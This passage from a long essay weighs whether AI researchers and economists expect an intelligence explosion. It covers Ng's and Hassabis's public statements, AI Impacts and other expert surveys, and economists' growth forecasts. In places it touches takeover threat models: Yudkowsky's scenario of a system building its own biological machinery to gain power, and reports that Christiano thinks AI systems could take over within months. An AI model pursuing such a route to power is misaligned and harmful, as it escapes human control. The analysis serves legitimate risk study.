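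LeCun's expectation that people will test and correct one system after another is most plausible for skills that take a long time to assess. If a company wants a model that can manage a project for six months, the most direct way to find out whether a new version is better is to let it manage some projects for six months. The company can simulate projects or score shorter tasks, but then it has to trust that those scores predict how well the model will manage real projects.

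The argument is much stronger outside computing. Testing whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years. A designer who thinks faster doesn't speed up the materials, machines and suppliers needed to build a chip factory. Politics and business pose a further problem, because people react to what an AI does and nobody can run the same election twice. Robotics falls in between, since simulation can replace much of the physical practice, but engineers still have to check the result on real objects.

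These are also areas that an AI would have to master to turn intelligence into power. Yudkowsky suggests a shortcut in which a system that could work out which proteins fold into the shapes it wants would build its own biological machinery, and would then no longer need most of the human economy. Hawkins's objection applies to this plan, because the system would have to test whether its molecules behave as predicted. This testing would require some minimum time, but it may be short. If each round of laboratory tests takes a month, human scientists who need 50 rounds would finish in a little over four years, while a system that predicts well enough to need only five rounds would finish in five months.

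## Ng and Hassabis: doubts about urgency, and a changed position

Hawkins and LeCun base their doubts on theories of learning, whereas Andrew Ng and Demis Hassabis have mostly commented on superintelligent AI in interviews, talks and short essays. The technology changed enormously over the decade in which they made these comments, so the date of each comment matters, as does which of the five claims it addresses: that AI will improve AI, and that the process will be fast, local, near and dangerous.

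### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 a journalist asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out humanity. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng replied that he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that people may colonize Mars in a few hundred years and overcrowding there may then be a serious problem, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

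Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he didn't know. When the journalist asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, he answered that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He cited machine translation systems that had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that text, so Ng concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

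Ng used the Mars comparison for at least two years. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reports hearing it at a conference, where Ng also admitted that intelligent robots might be possible some day. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer he wrote while at Baidu, Ng applied it to "evil superintelligence" and pointed out that nobody had even landed on Mars yet. In *AI's Promise and Risks*, Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017) quote a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

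These remarks are denials that dangerous AI is near and that the AI of the time was on a path to threatening anyone. They don't address whether AI will improve AI, how fast that would go, or whether one project could outgrow the rest. Ng was also answering a somewhat different worry from Bostrom's. He talked about evil and sentience, but a very capable system with a badly chosen goal could do great harm without being either.

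Ng's main concern was jobs. He thought fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he also said the hype was helping whitewash the more serious problem of job displacement. His argument is about priorities, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion in the distant future could accept all of it.

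### What the comparison takes for granted

The Mars comparison is persuasive partly because populations grow slowly. A colony of 1,000 people growing by 3 percent a year would take about 470 years to reach a billion, and everyone could see it happening. If AI capability doubled every month, it would increase a millionfold in 20 months. Ng's conclusion that the work could wait therefore depends on a long gap between the first signs of trouble and the trouble itself, and Bostrom argues that there might be no such gap. In effect, Ng assumed the gradual view without arguing for it.

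He also wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one". This is hard to reconcile with a wait of hundreds of years. Hanson shares Ng's long timelines but agreed that a breakthrough nobody could predict would justify acting now.

Ng's technical doubts have proved more accurate than his timescale. Almost all the economic value of deep learning in those years came from supervised learning, which needs examples that people have labelled. Ng was right that progress required other methods. He named unsupervised learning as an exciting alternative because it can use much more data, and large language models later learned mainly from unlabelled text. Today's models translate very well, but they train on far more text than any person reads, so his point about how differently people learn still holds.

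Ng made all these remarks between 2015 and 2017, at least five years before ChatGPT. He was judging the systems of that time, so the remarks don't show what he thinks in late 2026.

### Hassabis before the "foothills"

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and later shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. He took the risks of advanced AI seriously from early on. Splinter's 2015 article contrasts him with Ng because he had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. In January 2017 he joined Bostrom, Musk and others on a panel about superintelligence at a Future of Life Institute conference, according to its programme. Ng was still comparing fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars two months later.

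In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews, Ford (2018) asked Hassabis about Bostrom's fears. Hassabis placed himself "in the middle". He agreed that the control problem, how people can stay in charge of systems more capable than themselves, needed much more research. But he was "very confident" that people would manage the risks, because researchers had only just begun to analyse how working systems functioned internally. He expected most of these systems to stop being black boxes over the next decade, which would ease many of the fears held outside the field. Ford let his interviewees revise their answers, so this was probably a considered view.

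Hassabis was disagreeing there about danger, but he also implied that human-level AI wasn't near. He listed several milestones, including better language understanding, and said the field was a long way from all of them. Language then improved much faster than he had expected. In a 2026 conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he called this probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. He hadn't expected a system to learn language from the internet without having to act in the world, and the fact that one did is also a difficulty for Hawkins's theory.

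By 2025 Hassabis was treating self-improving AI as something to prepare for. He describes staying in control of very capable, self-improving systems as "an extremely difficult challenge" in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Wilkins (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* that Hassabis gave a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five to ten years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

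Hassabis discussed the self-improvement loop more directly in January 2026, when he debated Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at a World Economic Forum session in Davos called "The Day After AGI". In a transcript on Versolexis, he says it "remains to be seen" whether the loop that all the laboratories are working on can close without a human in it. One of his reasons, which resembles Hawkins's argument, is that a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment to check it, and experiments take time. Another is that AI systems could solve existing problems but couldn't yet think of the right question or theory. He didn't think such systems were impossible, but he thought one or two ingredients might be missing.

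Hassabis told the investor Harry Stebbings, in another transcript on Versolexis, that performance had almost doubled with each of the first generations of large language models. He said this had to slow down at some point, though he thought the returns to building larger systems were still very good. He also said that researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable scale, or it may fail in the main system. This is first-hand support for the economists' argument that computing power is a bottleneck, though the head of a laboratory has an interest in arguing for more chips.

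Hassabis comes closest to the gradual view in these early 2026 remarks. He gives reasons to doubt that the process will be fast, but leaves open whether it will happen.

### The "foothills of the singularity"

In May 2026 Hassabis closed Google's annual developer conference by saying that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The remark surprised people partly because he usually speaks with restraint, as The Decoder notes. It also looked like a reversal, because in January he had called Musk's talk of the singularity "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).

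Much of Hassabis's apparent reversal comes from how he uses the word "singularity". Techyes reports that he had earlier told Bloomberg it was "another word for a full AGI arriving", which isn't what the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil meant by it. At Stanford in the week of the conference, he explained that he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, and that there was still much more work to do. So his remark was about how near AGI is, and someone who expects no intelligence explosion could have made it.

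Hassabis's forecasts shifted by a few years at most, much less than his language did. In June 2025 he put the even-odds date for AGI between 2030 and 2035. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he still broadly expects it around 2030 but sees 2029 as possible. At Stanford he said 2030, give or take a year.

Hassabis told Axios that only "soft self-improvement" existed so far, meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. This is well short of what Bostrom calls crossover, because engineers still direct the work. That August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people across the industry still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. But Hassabis also said that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on systems that would speed up their own development, and that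 these would bring both faster research and new risks.

*AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Hassabis as saying that the change will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. At Stanford he said this meant a decade instead of a century. A decade lies on the border between Bostrom's moderate and slow takeoffs, but Bostrom was timing the growth of a machine's abilities, while Hassabis was timing its effects on society, which could lag years behind. Hassabis still expects far more from AI than Cowen does. He complained at Stanford that economists keep asking where AI shows up in GDP when they should be planning for it.

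He said less about whether one project could pull ahead. At Stanford he remarked that within a few months the public gets nearly everything the leading laboratories have. That fits Hanson's view that innovations leak.

### The call for urgent action

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis called for "urgent action" on the risks of approaching AGI. He wrote that people would need robust safeguards to keep control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". His main proposal was a US standards body for the most advanced models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the securities industry's federally supervised self-regulator. Companies would at first volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before its maker could offer it in the US. If the risks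 became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Since 2018, Hassabis has changed his view most clearly on whether researchers' understanding of AI will keep pace with its capability. He told Ford that researchers would understand these systems well within a decade. Eight years later, he wrote that "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He remained confident that people could solve the technical problems, but only if they gave themselves enough time, which he said they weren't doing. He has therefore changed his position on how near and how dangerous advanced AI is. He has also become more specific about self-improvement, which he had not previously rejected.

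On 5 August, three weeks after the essay, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He would also continue to lead the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the running of Google DeepMind, including its Gemini models, while Hassabis advises him and concentrates on the wider consequences of AGI. Nolan (2026) explains in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai and doesn't hold the title of CEO.

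In September, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported the opening of a forum for essays on those consequences. Hassabis co-signed the institute's introductory essay, which said that the approach of AGI made interdisciplinary thinking urgent. In November, the institute published *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), which lists recursive self-improvement as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence.

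### How far to trust public statements

Public records are useful evidence of what a well-informed person was willing to say on a given date. Hassabis was running Google DeepMind in May 2026 and could see its unreleased work, so his description of self-improvement as still "soft" is better evidence about that company than an outsider's guess.

The line is weaker evidence of what Hassabis privately believed, because he chose it for its effect. He told Axios that he had used "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists prepare, and he told Semafor that he and others had debated the line "back and forth" before the conference. His dated forecasts are more useful because they can turn out wrong.

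Commercial motives are hard to rule out. At Stanford, Hassabis suggested that some of his peers might have ulterior motives for their messaging, such as raising money. The same suspicion applies to a line that closed a two-hour product presentation. But a critic could find a motive for almost any statement. In 2015, for example, Ng worked for a company that was investing heavily in AI, so he had a reason to play down fears that might lead to regulation.

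Hassabis may have had business reasons to want regulation in July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. A predictable review might suit Google better than that kind of negotiation. Nolan reports that Google was also struggling to keep up, with its next flagship model late and senior researchers leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic. A slowdown that applied to everyone would probably hurt Google less than the leader. None of this shows that either man was insincere.

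Hassabis said at Stanford that he would have preferred to develop AGI in something like CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, even if it had taken perhaps ten years longer. The remark deserves more weight because it goes against his interests as the head of a competing company, and it suggests that his worry about the race is real.

Neither man's views can be taken as typical of AI researchers. People who run AGI companies tend to have believed in AGI before they started, and Hassabis says he has worked towards it all his life. His expectation that it will come soon is therefore weak evidence of what a typical researcher expects. He wrote that even the experts disagree, and he told the Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain".

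### Do they belong on the list?

Vinding's reading list of doubts about a sudden takeoff contains nothing written by Ng or Hassabis. It does include Ford's book, which interviews both men, but Ford interviewed Bostrom as well, so appearing in it is no evidence of scepticism. Sorted by claim, the two records look like this:

| Claim | Ng, 2015–2017 | Hassabis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve AI | No position | Already true in a "soft" form; unsure about the full loop |
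| Fast | Assumed plenty of warning | Sees causes of delay; expects social change over about a decade |
| Local | No position | Describes a close race, with no clear forecast |
| Near | Denied | AGI around 2030 |
| Dangerous | Saw no realistic path from the AI of the time | Serious enough for urgent action |

In the mid-2010s, Ng thought superintelligence was too remote to work on. His Mars comparison is not about how an intelligence explosion would happen, so it doesn't show that he rejects the explosion itself.

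Hassabis should come off the list because he doesn't clearly reject an intelligence explosion in any of these interviews and essays. The best reason to keep him is that he expects several technologies, rather than a single breakthrough, to transform society over about ten years. That makes him something of a gradualist about speed, but he also thinks the self-improvement loop might close and wants safeguards ready in case it does.

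## What surveys of AI researchers show

The best evidence of how common the gradual view is among AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The 2023 round was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, and it included a question about an intelligence explosion.

### The 2,778 respondents

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts looked up everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it found email addresses for 92 percent of them, or 20,066 people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. It offered each participant $50, and 2,778 people (15 percent) answered at least one question, nearly all of whom finished the survey. The 2022 round drew on only two of the six venues and had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17 percent.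 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published both rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, two years after the 2023 responses came in.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to only some of the participants. About one respondent in nine, 299 people, answered the question about an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts chose them at random, so they should resemble the rest, but with a group this small the larger percentages could be off by five or six points by chance.

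### The explosion question

These respondents read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They then estimated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

| Answer | Probability | 2016 | 2023 |
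|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

In the 2023 survey, 47 percent of respondents put the chance that the intelligence explosion argument is right at 40 percent or less, and 29 percent put it above 60 percent. The difference is statistically significant, but the doubters weren't a majority, and the median answer was "about even". Only 23 percent chose the lowest range of probabilities, and no other answer amounts to rejecting the argument.

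Researchers' opinions about an intelligence explosion hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band, the average probability was 43 percent in 2016 and 44 percent in 2023. Over the same period, researchers considerably changed their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. AI Impacts defines it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of reaching it by 2060. Fourteen months later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. The median answer to the explosion question was the same in 2022 and 2023. Researchers seem to treat the date of human-level AI and what follows it as separate questions, as Bostrom does.

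### Two years or thirty

AI Impacts asked other random groups two related questions that assumed high-level machine intelligence already exists. The first was how likely it was that global technological improvement would then speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. The second was how likely it was that there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and the median answer was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. The medians were the same in 2016, except that the last was 50 percent.

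The second of these questions provides the best survey evidence for the gradual view. The median respondent gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of under two years, which would be fast or moderate on Bostrom's scale. The wording favored a higher estimate. The period starts once machines outdo human workers at every task, which is well past Bostrom's starting point of an ordinary adult. It ends when machines are vastly more capable or just vastly cheaper, so a machine with the skill of a good human expert at a thousandth of the price would qualify.

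However, much of the remaining probability falls between two and 30 years. The answers don't distinguish three years, which would be alarmingly quick, from 25, which almost anyone would call gradual. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion but gave it substantial credence, which seems a fair reading.

### How much a "yes" concedes to Bostrom

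A researcher could answer "quite likely" to the five-year question and still reject most of Bostrom's claims, because the question is about technological progress as a whole, which could speed up without any single project getting ahead. Hanson rejects a local explosion but expects very fast growth across the whole economy, so he could consistently give that answer.

The question doesn't require a sudden leap either. If the pace of progress rose by 58 percent a year, progress would be ten times as fast after five years, with little change from one month to the next. Over those five years, the world would make about 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" both for loops in which the intelligence of successive systems explodes and for loops that only multiply the speed of progress or soon fizzle out. If progress became ten times as fast and its pace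 then levelled off, the survey's argument would be correct without an explosion in Bostrom's sense.

Researchers who doubt this modest version should usually doubt Bostrom's too, and so should some who accept it. The share who doubt a sudden, local explosion is therefore probably above 47 percent and may well be a majority.

In one respect, however, the question's scenario is more demanding than Bostrom's, because it requires technology in general to speed up, including drugs, batteries and buildings. A researcher who expects AI software to improve explosively while clinical trials and construction continue at their usual pace should answer "unlikely", and would be counted among the doubters despite agreeing with Bostrom about AI. The answers don't show how many people reasoned this way. The words "could cause" are also ambiguous, so someone who thinks a tenfold speed-up is possible but improbable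 might reasonably give either a high or a low answer.

AI Impacts never asked the question that would show whether most researchers reject an intelligence explosion, so the claim that they do is a guess. The claim that most researchers expect one has even less support. Even for the survey's modest version of an intelligence explosion, that claim would be true only if nearly everyone who answered "about even" meant slightly more likely than not.

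### How far wording moves the answers

Other parts of the survey show how much such answers depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this point by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

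The form of the question also had a large effect. Half the participants named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability of existing, and the other half estimated the probability that it would exist by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

AI Impacts used only one version of the five-year question, so nobody knows how much a different version would have changed the answers. The version it used may have raised them somewhat, because respondents read an argument for an intelligence explosion but none of the objections to it, such as chip shortages and slow experiments.

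The explosion results are a simple count of answers, so they don't depend on the judgement calls needed to produce the survey's dates. To get those dates, analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

Open questions produce different results. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers to name whatever worried them most about AI. The centre concluded that long-term existential threats were not their main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. Both results can be right, since a person can think a disaster 5 percent likely and worry more about something else.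 An open question can show what is on people's minds, but it can't measure how many would accept an argument after reading it.

### The 85 percent who didn't answer

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the survey's value because its response rate was so low. The reader argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently.

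AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several replies to the concern about selection bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so the questions on risk couldn't have led most people to decline. Only about 10 percent of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median chance of extinction, 5 percent, as everyone else. AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents and found some biases in the opposite direction. For example, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer, and those who did answer expected human-level AI sooner.

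These are good replies, but they mostly support the figures on extinction, for which the median holds up across several wordings and groups. The median on the explosion question is more fragile. If 51 percent of non-respondents doubt the argument, compared with 47 percent of respondents, the median for everyone AI Impacts contacted drops from "about even" to "unlikely", and a difference that small could easily exist. The finding that believers are a minority is much safer. To overturn it, about 54 percent of non-respondents would have to put the chance above 60 percent, nearly twice the share among respondents.

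### Whether machine learning authors are experts on this

Publishing at a leading conference shows that someone can do AI research. But whether AI doing research would make technology advance ten times faster depends partly on economics, chip supplies and laboratory work, which few machine learning papers cover. Only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. Grace and colleagues caution that their participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

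The participants also misjudged a part of their own subject, AI's ability in mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. By 2026, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Computers can quickly check much of the work in both mathematics and AI research, so researchers who underestimated AI's ability in mathematics may also have underestimated its ability in AI research.

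The researchers have experienced the pace of progress directly, and 60 percent said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time working in it, while 17 percent said the first half was faster. This is evidence that progress accelerated, but the field also gained a lot of money, chips and researchers over the same years, so it is weak evidence on whether AI was speeding up its own development.

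Researchers' judgments are more reliable when the question is about methods. In another survey, 76 percent of the 475 respondents, all members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Many researchers therefore shared LeCun's doubts about language models, though those doubts concern how near such AI is, not how fast a takeoff would be.

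### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel exists so that someone can later check its forecasts, which makes them more useful. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the panel collects predictions every month from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments).

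The panel began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It is broader than a survey of AI researchers. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Only 20 of the people from industry worked for one of five leading AI companies.

The panel's best-known result concerns a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance and a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant, a 28 percent chance.

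The institute had misread its own question. Panel members had predicted what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. Suppose one expert is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 percent chance that no one will. Both could answer 23 percent, although only the second sees any chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

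Even when read correctly, the figure is only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion. The scenarios describe what AI can do by a certain date, and AI could reach the capabilities in the rapid scenario through steady improvement or a sudden jump.

The institute designed its fourth set of questions to address the idea of AI improving AI more directly. The panel answered them between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and its forecasts implied fast growth in the industry but showed no sign of a runaway process. The median expert expected the leading AI companies' market value per employee to rise by about 40 percent by the end of 2030, and the capacity of the largest data centres to reach 2.6 times its 2024 level.

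The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The miss was smaller than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a comment under the article. But the institute had previously found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests. In the panel's first set of questions, the median expert also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and it happened the year after the forecast.

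People who underestimate how fast AI passes tests may also underestimate how fast it could improve itself, so the panel's modest forecasts deserve somewhat less weight. But this doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, since test scores can also rise quickly when AI capability grows steadily.

The institute also helped write a question that avoids most of the ambiguity in the AI Impacts version. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked how likely the rate of AI progress was to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers at AI research by 2027. The question is specifically about AI, so respondents don't have to guess how fast hospitals or factories will change. Only eight experts and ten superforecasters took part, far too few to measure opinion in the field.

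### What researchers say in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. The interviewees read a definition much closer to Bostrom's, in which AI builds better AI, each time faster than before, until the process no longer needs people.

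All but two of the 25 researchers were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as though it would naturally follow once AI automated AI research, but they disagreed widely about when and how quickly it would happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

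These proportions are weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most of those who accepted had an interest in the subject. Seven had published on it, eight came from related workshops, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations.

The split between academics and company researchers seems to conflict with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, where different kinds of experts gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The most likely explanation is that the panel mostly forecasts things people can measure within a few years. Participants in the interviews also largely agreed about the path from coding assistants to systems that develop AI on their own, and their predictions diverged only after that.

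The interviews are most useful on whether an explosion could be local, a question neither of the larger surveys asked. Twenty participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models able to speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Those who expected internal use said selling such a model would help competitors, and serving customers would use up computing power the company could spend on its own research. A startup founder argued instead that companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and need revenue to show investors.

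Hanson's case against a local explosion depends heavily on companies selling their innovations or letting them leak. If the ten are right, companies would stop selling them just when AI became most useful for research, and his argument would depend on leaks alone.

### How old the answers are

Almost all of this evidence predates the rapid advances of autumn 2026.

| Survey | When people answered | Age in November 2026 |
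|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, first round | 2016 | About ten years |
| Second round | June to August 2022 | Just over four years |
| Third round | October 2023 | Three years |
| Interviews by Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | Just over a year |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, first three sets | Second half of 2025 | A year or more |
| The panel's fourth set | November and December 2025 | Just under a year |

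AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. It wrote in an FAQ posted on 31 October 2025 that the results were coming soon, and that notice was still up in June 2026.

The answers about an intelligence explosion may be less outdated than the predicted dates, since they barely changed between 2016 and 2023 while AI changed enormously. But in 2023 the respondents had to imagine AI doing research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. That figure covers one kind of research at one company and is far below "nearly all". Still, many researchers would now answer partly from experience.

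Several prominent people have changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a continuous takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. If AI transformed the world that quickly, there would be no time for the four-year doubling of world output he had predicted would come first. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports experts saying it may arrive as soon as next year. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that a group of AI pioneers and executives warned in September that the world wasn't ready for a rapid intelligence explosion.

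These reports show that some well-informed people have changed their minds, but not how far opinion has shifted across the field, because researchers who still think what they thought in 2023 don't make news the way someone who reverses a forecast or signs a warning does. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. The introduction to Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, describes belief in a fast takeoff as "widespread" among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety. That description could be true whether 29 percent or 70 percent of researchers held the belief.

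Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent said faster progress would. The difference suggests that researchers have become more worried, though the two surveys asked different questions of different people. Researchers can also expect gradual progress and still want a slowdown, because the gradual view implies nothing about how dangerous AI is.

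## What surveys of economists show

Economists know more than AI researchers about what makes an economy grow, though AI researchers may know best what AI will be able to do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. Co-authors Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell have also written about how AI could make growth explosive, so the survey wasn't purely the work of sceptics.

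### Who the economists were

Karger and colleagues used publication lists, conference programmes and staff directories to find people who study the economics of AI, or growth and technology more broadly. Every economist needed a doctorate in economics or a related field, a job as an economist with an organization in an OECD country, and either 300 citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions. The team also invited winners of the Nobel Prize in economics and other well-known economists, but only two of them joined the sample. Of the rest, 24 work on AI and 43 on growth and technology. The sample therefore has the right expertise for the question but includes few leading figures in the profession.

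The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 from think tanks. Participants took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

### Three versions of 2030

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Finishes years of research in months or days |
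| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Beats every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

An ability counted only if AI could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions covered what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. Karger and colleagues reminded participants that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use.

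On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Their combined 61 percent for at least moderate progress was close to the figures from the AI experts (62), the public (59) and the superforecasters (55). Each percentage is the chance that a panel of experts would later choose that scenario as the best overall match, so 14 percent isn't quite the chance that AI will do everything on the rapid list.

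### Strong AI and ordinary growth

Participants then forecast the annual growth of US GDP, first according to their overall beliefs and then on the assumption that each scenario comes true. These are the median answers, in percent a year:

| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | If rapid, 2025–2029 | If rapid, 2045–2049 | 80 percent range for the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
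| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

Most of these economists expect strong AI, but they don't forecast explosive growth even when told to assume very strong AI. No group's median is near 30 percent. Their forecast of 2.5 percent for the late 2020s is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, so they aren't pessimistic by the standards of their profession. At 3.5 percent, the economy would double in about 20 years instead of the 28 it would take at 2.5 percent. That would be a very good result for a rich country, but the United States has done it before. Its last ten-year period with growth above 3.5 percent was 1992 to 2001, according to *Forecasting the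 Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper.

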